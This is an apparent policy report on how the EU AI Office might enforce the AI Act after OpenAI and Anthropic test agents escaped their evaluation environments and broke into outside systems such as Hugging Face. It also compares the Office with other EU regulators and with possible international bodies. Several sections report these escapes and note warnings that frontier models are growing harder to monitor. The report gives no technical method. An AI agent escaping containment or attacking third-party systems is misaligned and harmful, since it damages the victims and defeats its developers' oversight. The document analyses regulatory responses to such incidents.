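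On 9 October, Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that Brussels was asking OpenAI and Anthropic for information about the incidents themselves. Five days later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described an investigation into both companies. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews report, states that the Office had judged that the documents the companies handed over voluntarily were insufficient.

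Henna Virkkunen did not name the companies in her Dublin speech on 14 October, as Constantin (2026) points out in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, and the topics she listed were those of the August letters. Some coverage nevertheless treats the speech as the announcement of the October requests. Better evidence for a separate round comes from people familiar with the matter, whom Bloomberg cited in December. They said the companies were asked in October for more detail about the breaches and whether any of the affected organisations were based in the EU.

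Virkkunen had met the Scientific Panel on 9 October. Its experts warned that leading developers were investing in ever more powerful models despite inadequate security and safety practices, and that many incidents might be going unreported. They also said that more capable models tend to drift further from their designers' objectives. There is no public sign that the panel issued a qualified alert about these concerns.

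In November the Commission asked both companies for more. Uuk summarises a report by Maximilian Henning of Rapporteur, according to which the questions covered:

- how many incidents had happened;
- where they had affected the EU;
- how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices;
- reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

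The last question matters for every later incident because a developer that cannot follow what its agents are doing cannot reliably stop or report them.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic, and that these could open that month or be delayed until January. The Commission did not confirm this. A spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission had announced no proceedings by 6 December. Published accounts of the October and November questions name only OpenAI and Anthropic, although Google had disclosed a similar incident in September.

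### The exemption for research and testing

Article 2(8) of the Act could prevent the Commission from fining either company over the incidents. It exempts "any research, testing or development activity regarding AI systems or AI models" before they are on the market or in service. The definition of a general-purpose model contains a matching exception. Zhang Ying argues in Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026) that the two exceptions together leave a structural gap, because lawmakers were thinking of finished models, not of what a model might do while its developer is still testing it.

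Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He thinks its drafters never imagined agents escaping from tests. He also called it "a bit of a stretch" to claim that an escaped agent has been put into service.

Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, is less certain. He told Soares that the Act is product legislation, built around when a company places something on the market or puts it into service. He sees no clear consensus on how the Office's powers apply to models still in testing.

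Article 2(8) has its own exception, for testing in real-world conditions. The Act uses that phrase for planned trials in which a company tries out a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory. A test that was supposed to stay in a closed environment is hard to describe that way, even though the agents attacked real companies.

The Commission has given two accounts of how far the Act reaches. In September it told Soares that the duties for advanced models apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its large pre-training run. In October an anonymous Commission official was more cautious, telling Euronews that "we won't enforce in the testing phase" but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The official gave Hugging Face as an example. The company operates worldwide, and the breach also affected customers in the EU. According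 to Euronews, the Commission compares such an escape to a virus getting out of a laboratory.

If the duties apply throughout a model's life, a developer that tests recklessly breaks the law even if nothing escapes. But if only an escape triggers enforcement, the Office has to wait until someone outside the company has been harmed.

The comparison with a virus has little basis in the Act's text. The research exemption ends when a company places a model on the market, and OpenAI did not supply its agents to Hugging Face. A judge might still hesitate to treat a break-in at another company as research, because the case for exempting research rests on the assumption that it stays inside the laboratory.

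### Arguments for applying the Act

Article 55 gives the Commission a firmer basis. It requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks that may stem from "the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of those models. Most development happens before release, so the word "development" would add little if the Act ignored everything before release. Article 52 also supports the Commission. A provider may have to notify the Commission of a model before training ends, so Parliament and the governments evidently expected some duties to apply that early.

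A provider can accept all this and still argue that it must account for risks created by a model's development, such as a weakness left by training, only once the model is on the market. It would then have no duty for a model it never releases. This narrower reading still gives the word "development" a purpose, but the Commission could examine development only in hindsight.

The people who spoke to Bloomberg said that, despite the exemption, the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This theory is close to the Commission's broader reading. Benifei also believes the Commission has the legal powers it needs, but he told Soares that the Office lacked the political backing, resources and expertise to use them.

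The Code of Practice also makes it awkward for OpenAI and Anthropic to argue that the law doesn't cover risks during development. Both signed its Safety and Security chapter, which covers a model's development and internal use as well as its release. Their commitments include reassessing risks after a serious incident and adding safeguards when the risks are no longer acceptable. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, suggested to Soares that regulators check whether the two companies are keeping these commitments.

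The Commission, however, can fine a provider only for breaching the Act, and it has always said that the Code creates no new obligations. OpenAI's lawyers could cite that position to argue that the Code cannot extend the Act to tests that Article 2(8) excludes.

The Commission may not need any of these arguments for GPT-5.6 Sol. Arnold and Llerena contrast Sol with the unreleased model, which suggests that OpenAI had already released Sol. If Sol was on the EU market during the test, the exemption does not apply, because it covers only testing before a model is on the market. All the duties in Article 55 would then apply to Sol.

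OpenAI could respond, as it does in its report, that the unreleased model was to blame, and Constantin notes that the EU's rules may not cover that model. It could also argue that the version of Sol in the test was not the one it was selling, since Zhang reports that OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for testing. This second argument is weak because reducing a model's safeguards for a test does not obviously create a new model.

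*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face breach, but that future incidents may fall outside the reporting duty. An escape involving only unreleased models would be an obvious candidate.

Less is publicly known about Anthropic's models. Reuters refers to "some of its Claude AI models" and Euronews to a recent one, but neither makes clear whether customers in the EU could already use them. The Commission can find this out through an information request, and the answer could make the case against Anthropic much stronger or much weaker than the one against OpenAI.

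### Models that never leave the company

A developer can also use a model internally for months without selling it. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that companies cannot assume such models are outside the Act. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a memorandum from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, identifies four ways the Act's rules on scope could be read to cover internal use. It also examines objections to these readings, including the exception for scientific research.

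One provision he analyses, Article 2(1)(c), covers AI systems run outside the EU if people use their output inside it. An American developer whose internal agents write code for its European products might therefore come under the Act. But this provision would bring the developer under the rules on AI systems. The duties in Article 55 apply to providers of models, so the Commission would need a further step to apply them.

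Recital 97 in the preamble is more direct, because it excludes models with systemic risk from the exemption for purely internal use. It is the clearest statement in the Act that a powerful model is subject to supervision even if only its developer uses it.

Recitals help courts interpret a law but cannot override its articles, so a court could use the recital to decide in the Commission's favour only if it found Article 2(8) ambiguous. Internal use is a better test case for the Commission than the incidents it is investigating. An agent that does a company's ordinary work every day is no longer plausibly part of an experiment, whereas the OpenAI and Anthropic agents were being evaluated when they reached other companies' systems.

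Legislators can avoid much of this dispute by naming development in the law. Zhang reports that Illinois does this in its new AI safety act, and that California counts the computing power used in retraining towards its threshold. Even there, she writes, the main disclosure duties begin with deployment. Assessments of internal use and yearly outside audits provide indirect control over what happens earlier.

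### What a court would have to decide

A court would first have to establish when each model reached the EU market. The legal argument then depends on the answer:

| Status of the model | Does the exemption cover the test? | The Commission's best argument |
|---|---|---|
| On the EU market when the test ran | No | Article 55 applies in full |
| Released in the EU after the test | Probably, as far as the test itself is concerned | The provider had to assess risks from development by the time of release |
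| Never released in the EU | Yes, on a literal reading | "Development" in Article 55, together with Recital 97 |

The Commission should win in the first situation and has a reasonable case in the second. In the third, it would have to ask judges to give more weight to the law's purpose than to its wording. EU courts consider purpose, but they also expect a law that imposes fines to make clear in advance what it forbids. A provider that relied on the plain words of Article 2(8) would have a strong defence against a fine, even if the court adopted the Commission's reading for the future.

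Even if the Commission won the argument about testing, the dates would be a problem. All the known OpenAI and Anthropic incidents happened before 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to fine model providers.

The Commission could get around this by basing its case on what the companies did afterwards. If a provider was still selling a model in September with a poor assessment of its escape risk, the breach continued into the period when fines were possible. The November questions suit such a case because they are about how the companies have changed their practices since the incidents. A failure to report RubyGems might also count as a continuing breach, if the law required a report.

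The court would also have to decide whether an escape proves that a risk assessment was inadequate. Article 55 requires providers to assess and reduce risks, but not to prevent every failure. Gori raised a similar issue with Soares, noting that EU law on defective products lets a manufacturer argue in its defence that it lost control of the product unwillingly. He asked whether it is enough for an AI company to say that it did not want this to happen, or whether regulators should look at what it did to prevent it. The escapes in late May are the most damaging evidence against OpenAI, because from then on the company knew that agents could escape its test environment.

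### Detection, speed and dependence on companies

As far as public accounts show, the AI Office did not discover any of these incidents. Hugging Face detected the attack on its own systems. Outside researchers exposed the RubyGems case about four months after it happened, and Anthropic and Google disclosed their own incidents. In November the Commission was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been.

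This is partly unavoidable, because no regulator can watch every test at every developer. Supervisors in other industries also rely on companies to report accidents, but a plane crash or a chemical spill is hard to hide. When an agent breaks into a computer system, the victim may not notice, or may not know that an AI developer was responsible. The developer's own records may then be the only evidence.

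The Office also relies on companies to set the standards by which it judges them. Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* that providers decide what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, without having to disclose these as decisions. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without dictating them. In the late-May escapes, for example, somebody at OpenAI decided to let the evaluation run, and a regulator that received only the final results would not have known to question that decision.

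The open letter of November, which Uuk describes, similarly calls on the EU to build the capacity to verify what providers tell it, for example about computing power and evaluation results, because the most demanding duties depend on the companies' own declarations. Hungary has gone further and proposed putting EU safety teams inside frontier developers. Such teams would be much more likely to hear about an escape early. But the Act gives the Commission no clear right to station staff in a company permanently, and two people at each of ten developers would take up 20 of the 38 staff the AI Safety unit had in July.

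The Commission's response has been slow compared with the pace of the technology, but about average for a regulator. Ten weeks passed between the talks in late July and the first reports of requests about the incidents. By 4 December, four and a half months had passed since OpenAI admitted responsibility, and the company had released GPT-6 Astra in the meantime. Pandit told Soares that providers can say they have fixed the problem, or that they have shut down one model and moved to another. He thought the more important question was which powers could prevent the next incident, and suggested that regulators might require restrictions on internet access until a developer has solved its safety problems.

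American authorities were not obviously faster. The Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, sent formal demands for documents to OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October, according to an Axios report that Bot Mutiny cites. By then, a non-profit had sued OpenAI under California's computer crime law over the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit. Neither the inquiry nor the lawsuit depends on when a model reached the European market.

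OpenAI began to change its practices before the October requests. In mid-September it disclosed further cases of agents taking unexpected actions and announced an internal framework for reporting incidents faster. The Commission was in contact with the company at the time, but so were journalists, outside researchers and worried employees, and no one can separate their influence from the Office's.

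The Act's clearest contribution so far is that OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to a regulator under a legal duty, and that both companies then had to answer formal questions about what had happened. The research exemption protects them less in their dealings with the regulator than it does over the incidents themselves. If either company gave false or misleading answers in October or November, the Commission could fine it for conduct that took place entirely after its powers began.

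## How earlier EU regulators compare

Comparable EU bodies took more than two years to impose their first penalty, so the AI Office's four months without fining a model provider is not slow by EU standards.

### Why governments delegate

A government that gives power to an outside body loses some control, so it needs a reason to delegate. Political scientists usually give three reasons.

One reason to delegate regulation to a European body is to make governments' commitments credible. A government may promise strict rules and then go easy on a company that employs thousands of its voters. Companies are more likely to believe the promise if somebody else enforces it. The Commission used to provide this credibility, but Majone (2000) argued that it was losing it as it became more political and closer to Parliament. He wanted to delegate more to independent European agencies that would work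 in networks with national regulators.

A simpler reason to delegate is expertise, because one specialised body can do technical work that 27 countries would otherwise duplicate. Governments may also delegate to stop national regulators from competing to be lenient. A country that hosts a large company collects its taxes, while the harm from weak supervision spreads across the EU, so each host is tempted to supervise a little less strictly than its neighbours.

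Governments rarely delegate without conditions. In *Delegation, Agency and Agenda Setting in the Treaty of Amsterdam*, Pollack (1999) treats them as principals who do not fully trust their agent. In that treaty, they gave new powers to the Commission, the Court of Justice and Parliament, but attached elaborate controls to them.

For AI, these theories predict different institutions. If governments mainly wanted to bind themselves, they would have created a separate agency with its own income and leaders with secure tenure. If they wanted expertise, they could just as well have pooled their few specialists inside the Commission, close to the people who draft the rules. If they feared a race, they would have centralised supervision of companies that can choose their host country and left a local hospital's AI system to national authorities. On Pollack's account, they would also have kept some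 means of restraining the supervisor.

The AI Act fits explanations based on expertise and the race much better than those based on commitment. It gave the Commission oversight of general-purpose models and left most AI systems to national authorities. Governments also kept some controls and added more in 2026, when the AI Office displaced their own regulators.

Such controls can defeat the purpose of delegating. Fabio Franchino's 2002 study of 601 provisions of EU legislation found that lawmakers generally attached more constraints when they delegated for credibility than when they delegated for efficiency, according to the abstract on European Sources Online. This is surprising, as he noted, because a promise is less credible if the people who made it can still interfere.

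### Four regimes

In data protection, the lead regulator is the authority of the country where a company has its main European base, which for many American technology companies is Ireland. Other national authorities can object to its draft decisions, and a board of all the national authorities settles the disputes.

Enforcement has been very uneven. *Closing the EU Enforcement Gap* (Zenner and Koomen, 2026) counts 416 fines by German authorities in 2024 and 281 by Spain's, while a dozen member states issued fewer than ten each. It also cites the privacy campaigner Max Schrems, who calculates that the Irish authority dismisses 99.93% of complaints without a substantive decision. Schrems's organisation brings many such complaints, so he is not neutral. Ireland did fine Meta €1.2 billion in 2023, but only after the other authorities insisted on a penalty.

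After a crisis in which failing banks pushed countries into debt, governments gave the European Central Bank (ECB) powers over banks that their own regulators had held for decades. Since November 2014 the ECB has directly supervised the largest banks in the euro area, using teams that include national supervisors.

Credit-rating agencies, which judge how likely borrowers are to repay, resemble the frontier AI industry because three firms with American roots dominate the market and sell much the same product everywhere. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) took over their supervision in July 2011, when national authorities had only just begun to register them. As with AI models, governments transferred this power to the EU before their own regulators had grown used to having it.

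| | Who decides | Who can be fined, and the maximum | Time from start to first sanction | Staff | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data protection | National authorities, led by the one where the company has its main EU base | Most organisations that handle personal data: 4% of turnover or €20 million, whichever is higher | Months for the first national fines; 2½ years for Ireland's first fine on a large platform | Over 200 at the Irish authority | The law requires it |
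| Digital Services Act | The Commission | Very large platforms and search engines: 6% of turnover | 2 years 3 months | Probably about 200 | None within the Commission |
| Bank supervision | The ECB | Large euro-area banks: 10% of turnover or twice the gain from the breach | About 3 years | More than 1,000 | The EU treaties guarantee it |
| Credit-rating agencies | ESMA's board of national regulators | Rating agencies: set amounts per breach, normally up to 20% of turnover | 3 years to a public censure, 4 to a fine | Over 300 in all of ESMA | Separate agency with its own fees |
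| AI Office (models) | The Commission | Model providers: 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | No sanction after 4 months | 72 in two enforcement units | None within the Commission |

The first penalties were often small. ESMA's first fine, on the rating agency DBRS in 2015, was €30,000, and Ireland's first fine on a large platform, Twitter, was €450,000. If the Commission moves as fast on AI models as it did under the Digital Services Act, it will impose its first fine around November 2028, by which time the provider will probably have replaced the model several times.

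The Irish record shows that legal independence does not guarantee vigorous enforcement. A regulator also needs enough staff, and it helps if its country does not depend on the companies it supervises. Such dependence is less of a problem for the Commission than for Ireland, at least with American developers.

### The case against X

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the EU law most similar to the AI Act's rules on models. The Commission enforces it through the same directorate-general, against services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These services must assess and reduce the systemic risks they create, much as Article 55 of the AI Act requires of providers of the most capable AI models. The Commission originally proposed in 2020 that national authorities take the main enforcement role, according to Verfassungsblog (2025).

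The Commission opened its first formal case under the Digital Services Act (DSA), against Elon Musk's platform X, in December 2023, less than four months after the law's duties began for the largest platforms. In July 2024 it sent X preliminary findings that its blue check marks misled users, its advertisement database was poor, and it put up barriers to researchers who wanted data. Slaughter and May's *European Commission finds X in breach of the DSA* explains that the harder questions, on illegal content and information manipulation, stayed open.

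The Commission took almost 17 months more to decide the three easier points. In May 2025, twenty members of the European Parliament complained of a "500-day delay" that could undermine the law's credibility (Agence Europe's *Legislation on digital services*). On 5 December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million in its first decision of this kind under the DSA.

X challenged the fine in the EU's General Court but still had to propose remedies. In July 2026 the Commission accepted its plan to improve the advertising database and give researchers better access. According to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026), the board of national regulators had judged the plan insufficient, mainly because of its audit arrangements, but could only advise. X has six months to carry out the plan and must then submit an audit, so outsiders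 will not know whether it complies until more than three years after the case began.

Two later fines are more relevant to AI because they punished companies for assessing their own risks badly. The Commission fined the shopping platform Temu €200 million after finding that its 2024 assessment of illegal products fell well short (The Paypers' *The European Commission fines Temu EUR 200 mln*). In July 2026 it fined AliExpress €550 million, partly for the same failing. So the Commission can fine companies for breaching even a vague duty to assess risk. Evidence was easier to get in those cases, though, since anyone can order an unsafe toy from a shopping site. To show that a developer underestimated what its model can do, officials may first need access to the model.

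### Grok and ChatGPT

In January 2026 the Commission opened a second case against X, over Grok, the xAI chatbot that X had integrated into its platform. Users had asked Grok to undress real people, including children, in photographs. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports that this produced at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. The Commission is examining whether X assessed the risks before adding Grok's functions (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026).

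Vergnolle finds that X never mentions Grok as a risk in its three annual risk reports, and in one it rates the spread of such images a "low risk item". She argues that X had to include Grok because it was either part of the platform or a related system. If she is right, the breach looks fairly clear, but the Commission had not decided the case by 3 December. AI developers could likewise leave the riskiest uses out of their reports to the Office.

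The Commission had to use the DSA in January because it could not yet enforce the AI Act's rules on models. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has also banned AI systems that generate such images (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*). A similar case could now fall under both laws.

In October 2025 OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search feature had an average of 120.4 million monthly users in the EU, far above the DSA's threshold. But it was unclear whether ChatGPT fit the legal category of "online search engine", because it writes answers where a search engine lists links. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) argued that the service's function should decide the matter. The Commission had hoped to finish in the first quarter of 2026 but did not designate ChatGPT until 31 August. OpenAI must comply by January 2027, according to Slaughter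 and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*.

This gives the Commission a second, and in some ways stronger, way to regulate OpenAI. The maximum fine under the DSA is twice that for breaching the model rules. The DSA also applies to a service that millions of Europeans already use, so there is no dispute about whether ChatGPT has reached the market. But it does not cover an unreleased model that escapes its test environment.

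OpenAI will also owe the DSA's annual supervision fee. The fee rises with the number of users but cannot exceed 0.05% of worldwide net income, according to *The case for a European Union digital enforcement authority* (2026), a paper from the Brussels think tank Bruegel. A company that makes a loss therefore pays no fee, regardless of how many users it has.

The AI Office and the teams for platforms and digital markets share a directorate-general, but Zenner and Koomen write that these groups have struggled to coordinate on common problems such as deepfakes.

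### American pressure

American politicians describe these rules as censorship or as a tax on American firms. The House Judiciary Committee (2025) argued that platforms can only reduce "disinformation" and "hate speech" by censoring their users. In August 2025 Donald Trump threatened extra tariffs or export controls on countries that used digital rules to "attack" American companies, according to The Irish Times' *How Trump protects Big Tech from big Brussels* (2025). Bruegel's *It is time for an independent European Digital Authority* (2025) reports that he also threatened sanctions on EU officials who enforce the DSA.

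There is good evidence that trade concerns delayed some decisions. The Irish Times' *Brussels stalls probe into Elon Musk’s X amid US trade talks* (2025) reported in July that officials considered any decision about an American company particularly sensitive during the talks. MLex reported that Commission President Ursula von der Leyen's team stopped a sanction against Google at the last minute that September because Trade Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič opposed it. Zenner and Koomen say von der Leyen personally delayed another Google fine in early 2026.

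The X case is less clear. *EU’s X investigation under DSA delayed by procedures, not politics* (Newman, 2025) disputed the general view that the Commission was trying to appease Trump. Other cases partly support this argument. The Commission took about 28 months to fine AliExpress, a Chinese company, and just under 24 to fine X. It opened a case against Meta in April 2024 and reached preliminary findings on scam advertisements only on 3 December 2026. Temu's case moved faster than any of these.

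Pressure seems to have affected when the Commission acted more than whether it acted. It fined Google €2.95 billion within days of the postponement in September 2025, and another €890 million in July 2026. It is much harder to know whether fear of tariffs made fines smaller or prevented cases from starting. Bruegel concedes that improper inaction is difficult to prove, because only the Commission and the company know what evidence there was. Zenner and Koomen consider a €120 million fine too small to change the conduct of a company with Musk's backing.

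In February 2025 Virkkunen said the coming Code of Practice would drop some of the tougher reporting requirements. She presented this as cutting red tape. Fortune (2025) described the signals about American influence as mixed. The final Code still required providers of the most capable models to send the Office unredacted reports, so any concession was limited.

In September 2026 the US Justice Department applied to support X's challenge at the General Court. It accused the Commission of trying to regulate American companies "not present or operating within its jurisdiction" (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*). Regnier replied that the Commission had plenty of evidence and that the court would decide. Going to court is a far better way to object than imposing a tariff, because judges can reject a bad argument. An AI developer that has never offered a model in the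 EU could make the same jurisdictional argument, and with more reason than X.

### The Meroni doctrine

A separate agency could have protected the Office from some of this pressure, but EU law limits how much discretion such agencies may have. The limit comes from a 1958 Court of Justice ruling in a case brought by Meroni, an Italian company. The High Authority, a forerunner of the Commission, had let two private bodies run a scheme that charged steelmakers to keep down the price of imported scrap, and Meroni contested its bill. The Court ruled that the High Authority could delegate clearly defined executive tasks under its own supervision, but not wide discretion over policy, because that would pass decisions to bodies that the treaty had not made responsible for them.

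The Court loosened this doctrine in 2014, when it upheld an EU law that allowed ESMA to ban short selling (selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back at a lower price). The United Kingdom, then a member state, had argued that the law gave the agency too much discretion. The Court disagreed because the law set precise conditions. ESMA could intervene only against a cross-border threat to markets or financial stability that national authorities had not adequately addressed. Its bans were temporary, and courts could review them.

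The ECB is in a stronger position because the treaty itself allows governments to give it supervisory tasks. A new AI agency would have no such basis, so it would have to stay within the limits that the Court accepted for ESMA.

Bruegel thinks that much of the Commission's digital enforcement would pass this test. Requesting information, testing products and auditing companies are technical tasks, and fines can follow fixed criteria. Deciding which companies fall under the rules, or whether they have reduced systemic risk enough, involves more judgement. Bruegel is still less concerned about the AI Act than about the Digital Markets Act, because it regards the AI Act as product law that leaves the enforcer little discretion.

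That argument is convincing for documentation duties but much less so for the most capable models. The Act does not define how much risk is acceptable, so whoever orders a dangerous model off the market has to decide that as well. Lawmakers could have an agency test models and investigate providers while the Commission kept the power to designate or withdraw a model. This would protect the evidence from political pressure, but not the final decision.

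The Office is part of the Commission, which may exercise wide discretion itself, so the question hardly arises. But the Commission also negotiates tariffs with the United States and wants European AI companies to grow. It could spare an American developer to protect a trade deal, or treat one harshly to help a European competitor. Bruegel warns of both risks and cites research on banking in which regulators were 44.7% less likely to begin enforcement against banks that lobbied them.

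### Proposals for an independent agency

Parliament's lead negotiators wanted a more independent AI Office from the start. PYMNTS's *MEPs push for new office to enforce the EU's AI rulebook* reported that they proposed giving it its own legal personality, funding and staff, and making it accountable to Parliament and the Council. The European Digital SME Alliance's *The case for an EU AI Agency* supported them, partly because an agency could help small companies innovate. An agency responsible for helping companies innovate would be freer from trade policy but would still have to promote the industry it supervised.

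Zenner, who works for Voss, and Koomen propose creating an independent agency in three steps. First, regulators would set up a forum to share information. Then, during the EU's 2028 to 2034 budget period, the Commission's health and digital executive agency, which now manages funding programmes, would become a Digital Enforcement Agency responsible for large platforms and model providers. Finally, the agency would become fully independent after a change to the EU treaties.

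Converting an existing agency should be cheaper than creating one, but without new legislation the converted agency would probably not be very independent or powerful. Executive agencies work under the Commission's supervision, and the 2003 regulation that governs them excludes tasks requiring discretion over political choices.

Bruegel argues for independence with a simple game. Suppose the EU gains 1 by enforcing a rule and loses 5 in a trade war. If the United States convincingly threatens to retaliate, enforcing the rule leaves the EU at −4 and giving way leaves it at zero, so the Commission gives way. If an independent agency makes the decision, the Commission cannot give way. Retaliation would then harm the United States without stopping the enforcement, so threatening it would be pointless.

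The game leaves out other ways to yield. Under pressure from Washington, EU lawmakers could weaken the law or cut the agency's budget. Threats may also continue for a while. In January 2026, the US State Department threatened the United Kingdom over an investigation of X by Ofcom, even though the British government does not control the regulator's cases. There is also a democratic objection, because European exporters would pay for a trade war that no elected politician had chosen to risk.

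Research partly supports making regulators independent. Bruegel cites a study of competition authorities in 30 countries, in which formally independent and larger authorities had better reputations for enforcement. Other studies Bruegel reviews found that the benefit disappeared when governments kept control in practice.

Even so, Bruegel recommends an agency only for the DSA at present. It argues that AI law is still changing too quickly, and that a separate agency would take experts away from the officials who have to revise it. Its model is the EU's new Anti-Money Laundering Authority, which will have just over 400 staff and supervise 40 financial groups. About half the staff will supervise the groups directly, or about five per group. The authority was created in 2024 and needs roughly four years to become fully operational.

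The Commission and national governments have long resisted giving up powers to a European digital agency, and governments do not want to pay for one (Bertuzzi 2026, *EU needs European digital agency to close enforcement gap, experts say*). According to Zenner and Koomen, Ireland protects its role as host to most of the American platforms, and Germany protects the powers of its federal and state authorities. Commission officials argue that people who enforce a law learn how to improve it. But opposition is not universal, since ministers from 13 countries discussed a single EU digital regulator in October 2025.

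For AI models, there are strong practical reasons not to move enforcement to an EU agency now. The Office took two years to recruit its staff and could lose some of them in a transfer, just as it prepares its first cases. The Commission could give it some protection without a new law, for example by keeping trade officials out of individual cases and publishing its reasons when it drops one. Article 112 of the AI Act requires an assessment in 2029 of whether enforcement needs an EU agency. If enforcement moves at the same pace as under the DSA, that assessment would come within about a year of the first fine on a model provider.

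## Whether a body beyond the EU could hold such powers

If the 2029 assessment leads to an EU agency for AI, that agency will still work under the EU's treaties and courts. Almost everything the AI Office can do to a company depends on those treaties and courts, so a body with members outside the EU would have to build substitutes for them.

### What the AI Office rests on

The Office enforces an EU regulation, which binds companies directly, without national legislation. The EU treaties also make a Commission fine enforceable in every member state, where the national authority may check only that the decision imposing it is authentic. By contrast, an international treaty normally binds only the states that ratify it, and a company has no obligations under it until its own government passes a law. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, governments promise to prohibit and punish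 certain conduct at home.

Companies can also challenge the Commission in a court whose rulings both sides obey. Most international courts hear only disputes between states, so a developer fined by a treaty body might have nowhere to appeal, and the body would have no court to confirm the fine. National courts could hear appeals and confirm fines, but courts in different countries might reach different conclusions about the same model.

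The EU also has a market of about 450 million people that few developers want to leave. A treaty body has no market of its own, but its members can restrict access to theirs. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, members restricted trade in those chemicals with countries outside the agreement, which gave outsiders a reason to join. An AI coalition could keep models off its members' markets if the developers refused inspection. Its members would have to be willing to cut off their own businesses too.

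The last of these supports is the hardest to reproduce outside the EU. EU governments have been pooling authority since the 1950s and are used to being outvoted. The AI Act needed only a qualified majority in the Council (55% of member states, representing 65% of the population), so no single government could veto it. By contrast, a state that dislikes a new treaty can stay out of it.

Bank regulation offers a partial substitute for a supranational authority. The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors, agrees on bank capital standards that have no legal force, and its members then write them into their own laws. This produces similar rules across countries, though slowly, and each country still supervises its own banks.

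Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway are outside the EU but already adopt its single-market law through the European Economic Area, which has its own surveillance authority and court. That authority can fine companies for breaking competition rules. But these small countries accept laws they cannot vote on in return for access to a much larger market, and it is hard to imagine the United States or China agreeing to that.

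### Security agencies and the developers' home states

The Office also lacks powers that oversight of frontier AI may need. Article 2(3) of the AI Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by public bodies or private companies. Lawmakers could not have given the Commission general authority over this area, because the Treaty on European Union leaves national security to each member state alone.

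The exclusion refers to AI systems, not models. If a developer sells a model to banks and an army uses it as well, the developer probably still has to give the Commission its documentation and risk assessment. But the Office cannot oversee the army's own system built on that model. Its oversight would be even more limited if a developer built a model solely for an intelligence agency. For risks such as large-scale cyberattacks, military and intelligence uses may be among the most important to watch.

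Treaty bodies have sometimes done what no EU regulator could. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons verified the destruction of military stockpiles in the United States and Russia, but both governments had agreed to let them in. The inspectors were also counting munitions that take years to destroy, whereas anyone with access to a model's weights can copy them in hours and keep the copy on another continent.

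The Office has little authority where the leading developers work. Its inspection powers stop at the EU's borders, and American courts generally do not enforce foreign fines, so the Commission's leverage over a company depends on the company's assets and customers in Europe. The US export directive of June 2026 showed that the US government can cut off access to a model worldwide within hours. The United States and China would be the most valuable members of a wider body, but they would also have to give up the most to join.

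### Have the EU's rules spread?

Supporters of a wider body can point out that 27 governments with different interests agreed on one supervisor, including three that had opposed binding rules for models months earlier. Most leading American developers then signed the Code of Practice. EU rules may also spread without a treaty, through what the legal scholar Anu Bradford named the "Brussels effect". A company that must meet a strict EU rule may find it cheaper to follow the rule everywhere, and other governments can then adopt the rule with less resistance from companies that already comply.

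The agreement among 27 governments is the weakest of these points. The governments used existing lawmaking procedures, and they gave up little control over models because none had yet begun to regulate them. The signatures show that a large market can get foreign developers to cooperate, which would help another body only if its members jointly closed their markets.

Bradford's theory gives a more useful test because it specifies when the effect should occur. The EU must have a large market, strict rules and the capacity to enforce them. Companies must be unable to escape by moving, and making a separate version for Europe must be impractical or too expensive.

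Frontier AI meets some of these conditions. A developer cannot escape the Act by moving its headquarters, since the duties depend on where it offers the model. But enforcement capacity is limited, and developers can easily treat Europe differently by delaying a release there, switching off a feature or keeping the strongest version for selected partners, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. By contrast, once a company has written a safety assessment for the EU, it can show the same document to other regulators with little extra effort. The Act's paperwork should therefore spread more readily than any restriction on the models. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework fits this prediction, since one document serves both the Code and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act.

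California's law is the most obvious candidate for a copy of the Code, but the similarities could easily come from a common source, since lawmakers in both places drew on what developers were already doing. The governor signed the law in September 2025, less than three months after the Commission published the Code. Like the Code, it requires large developers to have a written framework for catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents, normally within 15 days. However, California's legislature had passed an earlier frontier AI bill, which the governor vetoed, in August 2024, before work on the Code began. Both the bill and the law use a threshold of 10^26 operations, which also appeared in an American executive order of 2023, while the EU chose 10^25.

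California also uses different tools. Developers must publish their frameworks, whereas under the Code they send the full version to the Office in confidence. The state can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is tiny compared with 3% of a large company's worldwide turnover. Illinois has since passed its own AI safety act, but most state activity concerns narrower subjects. Duball gives chatbots and automated decision-making as examples.

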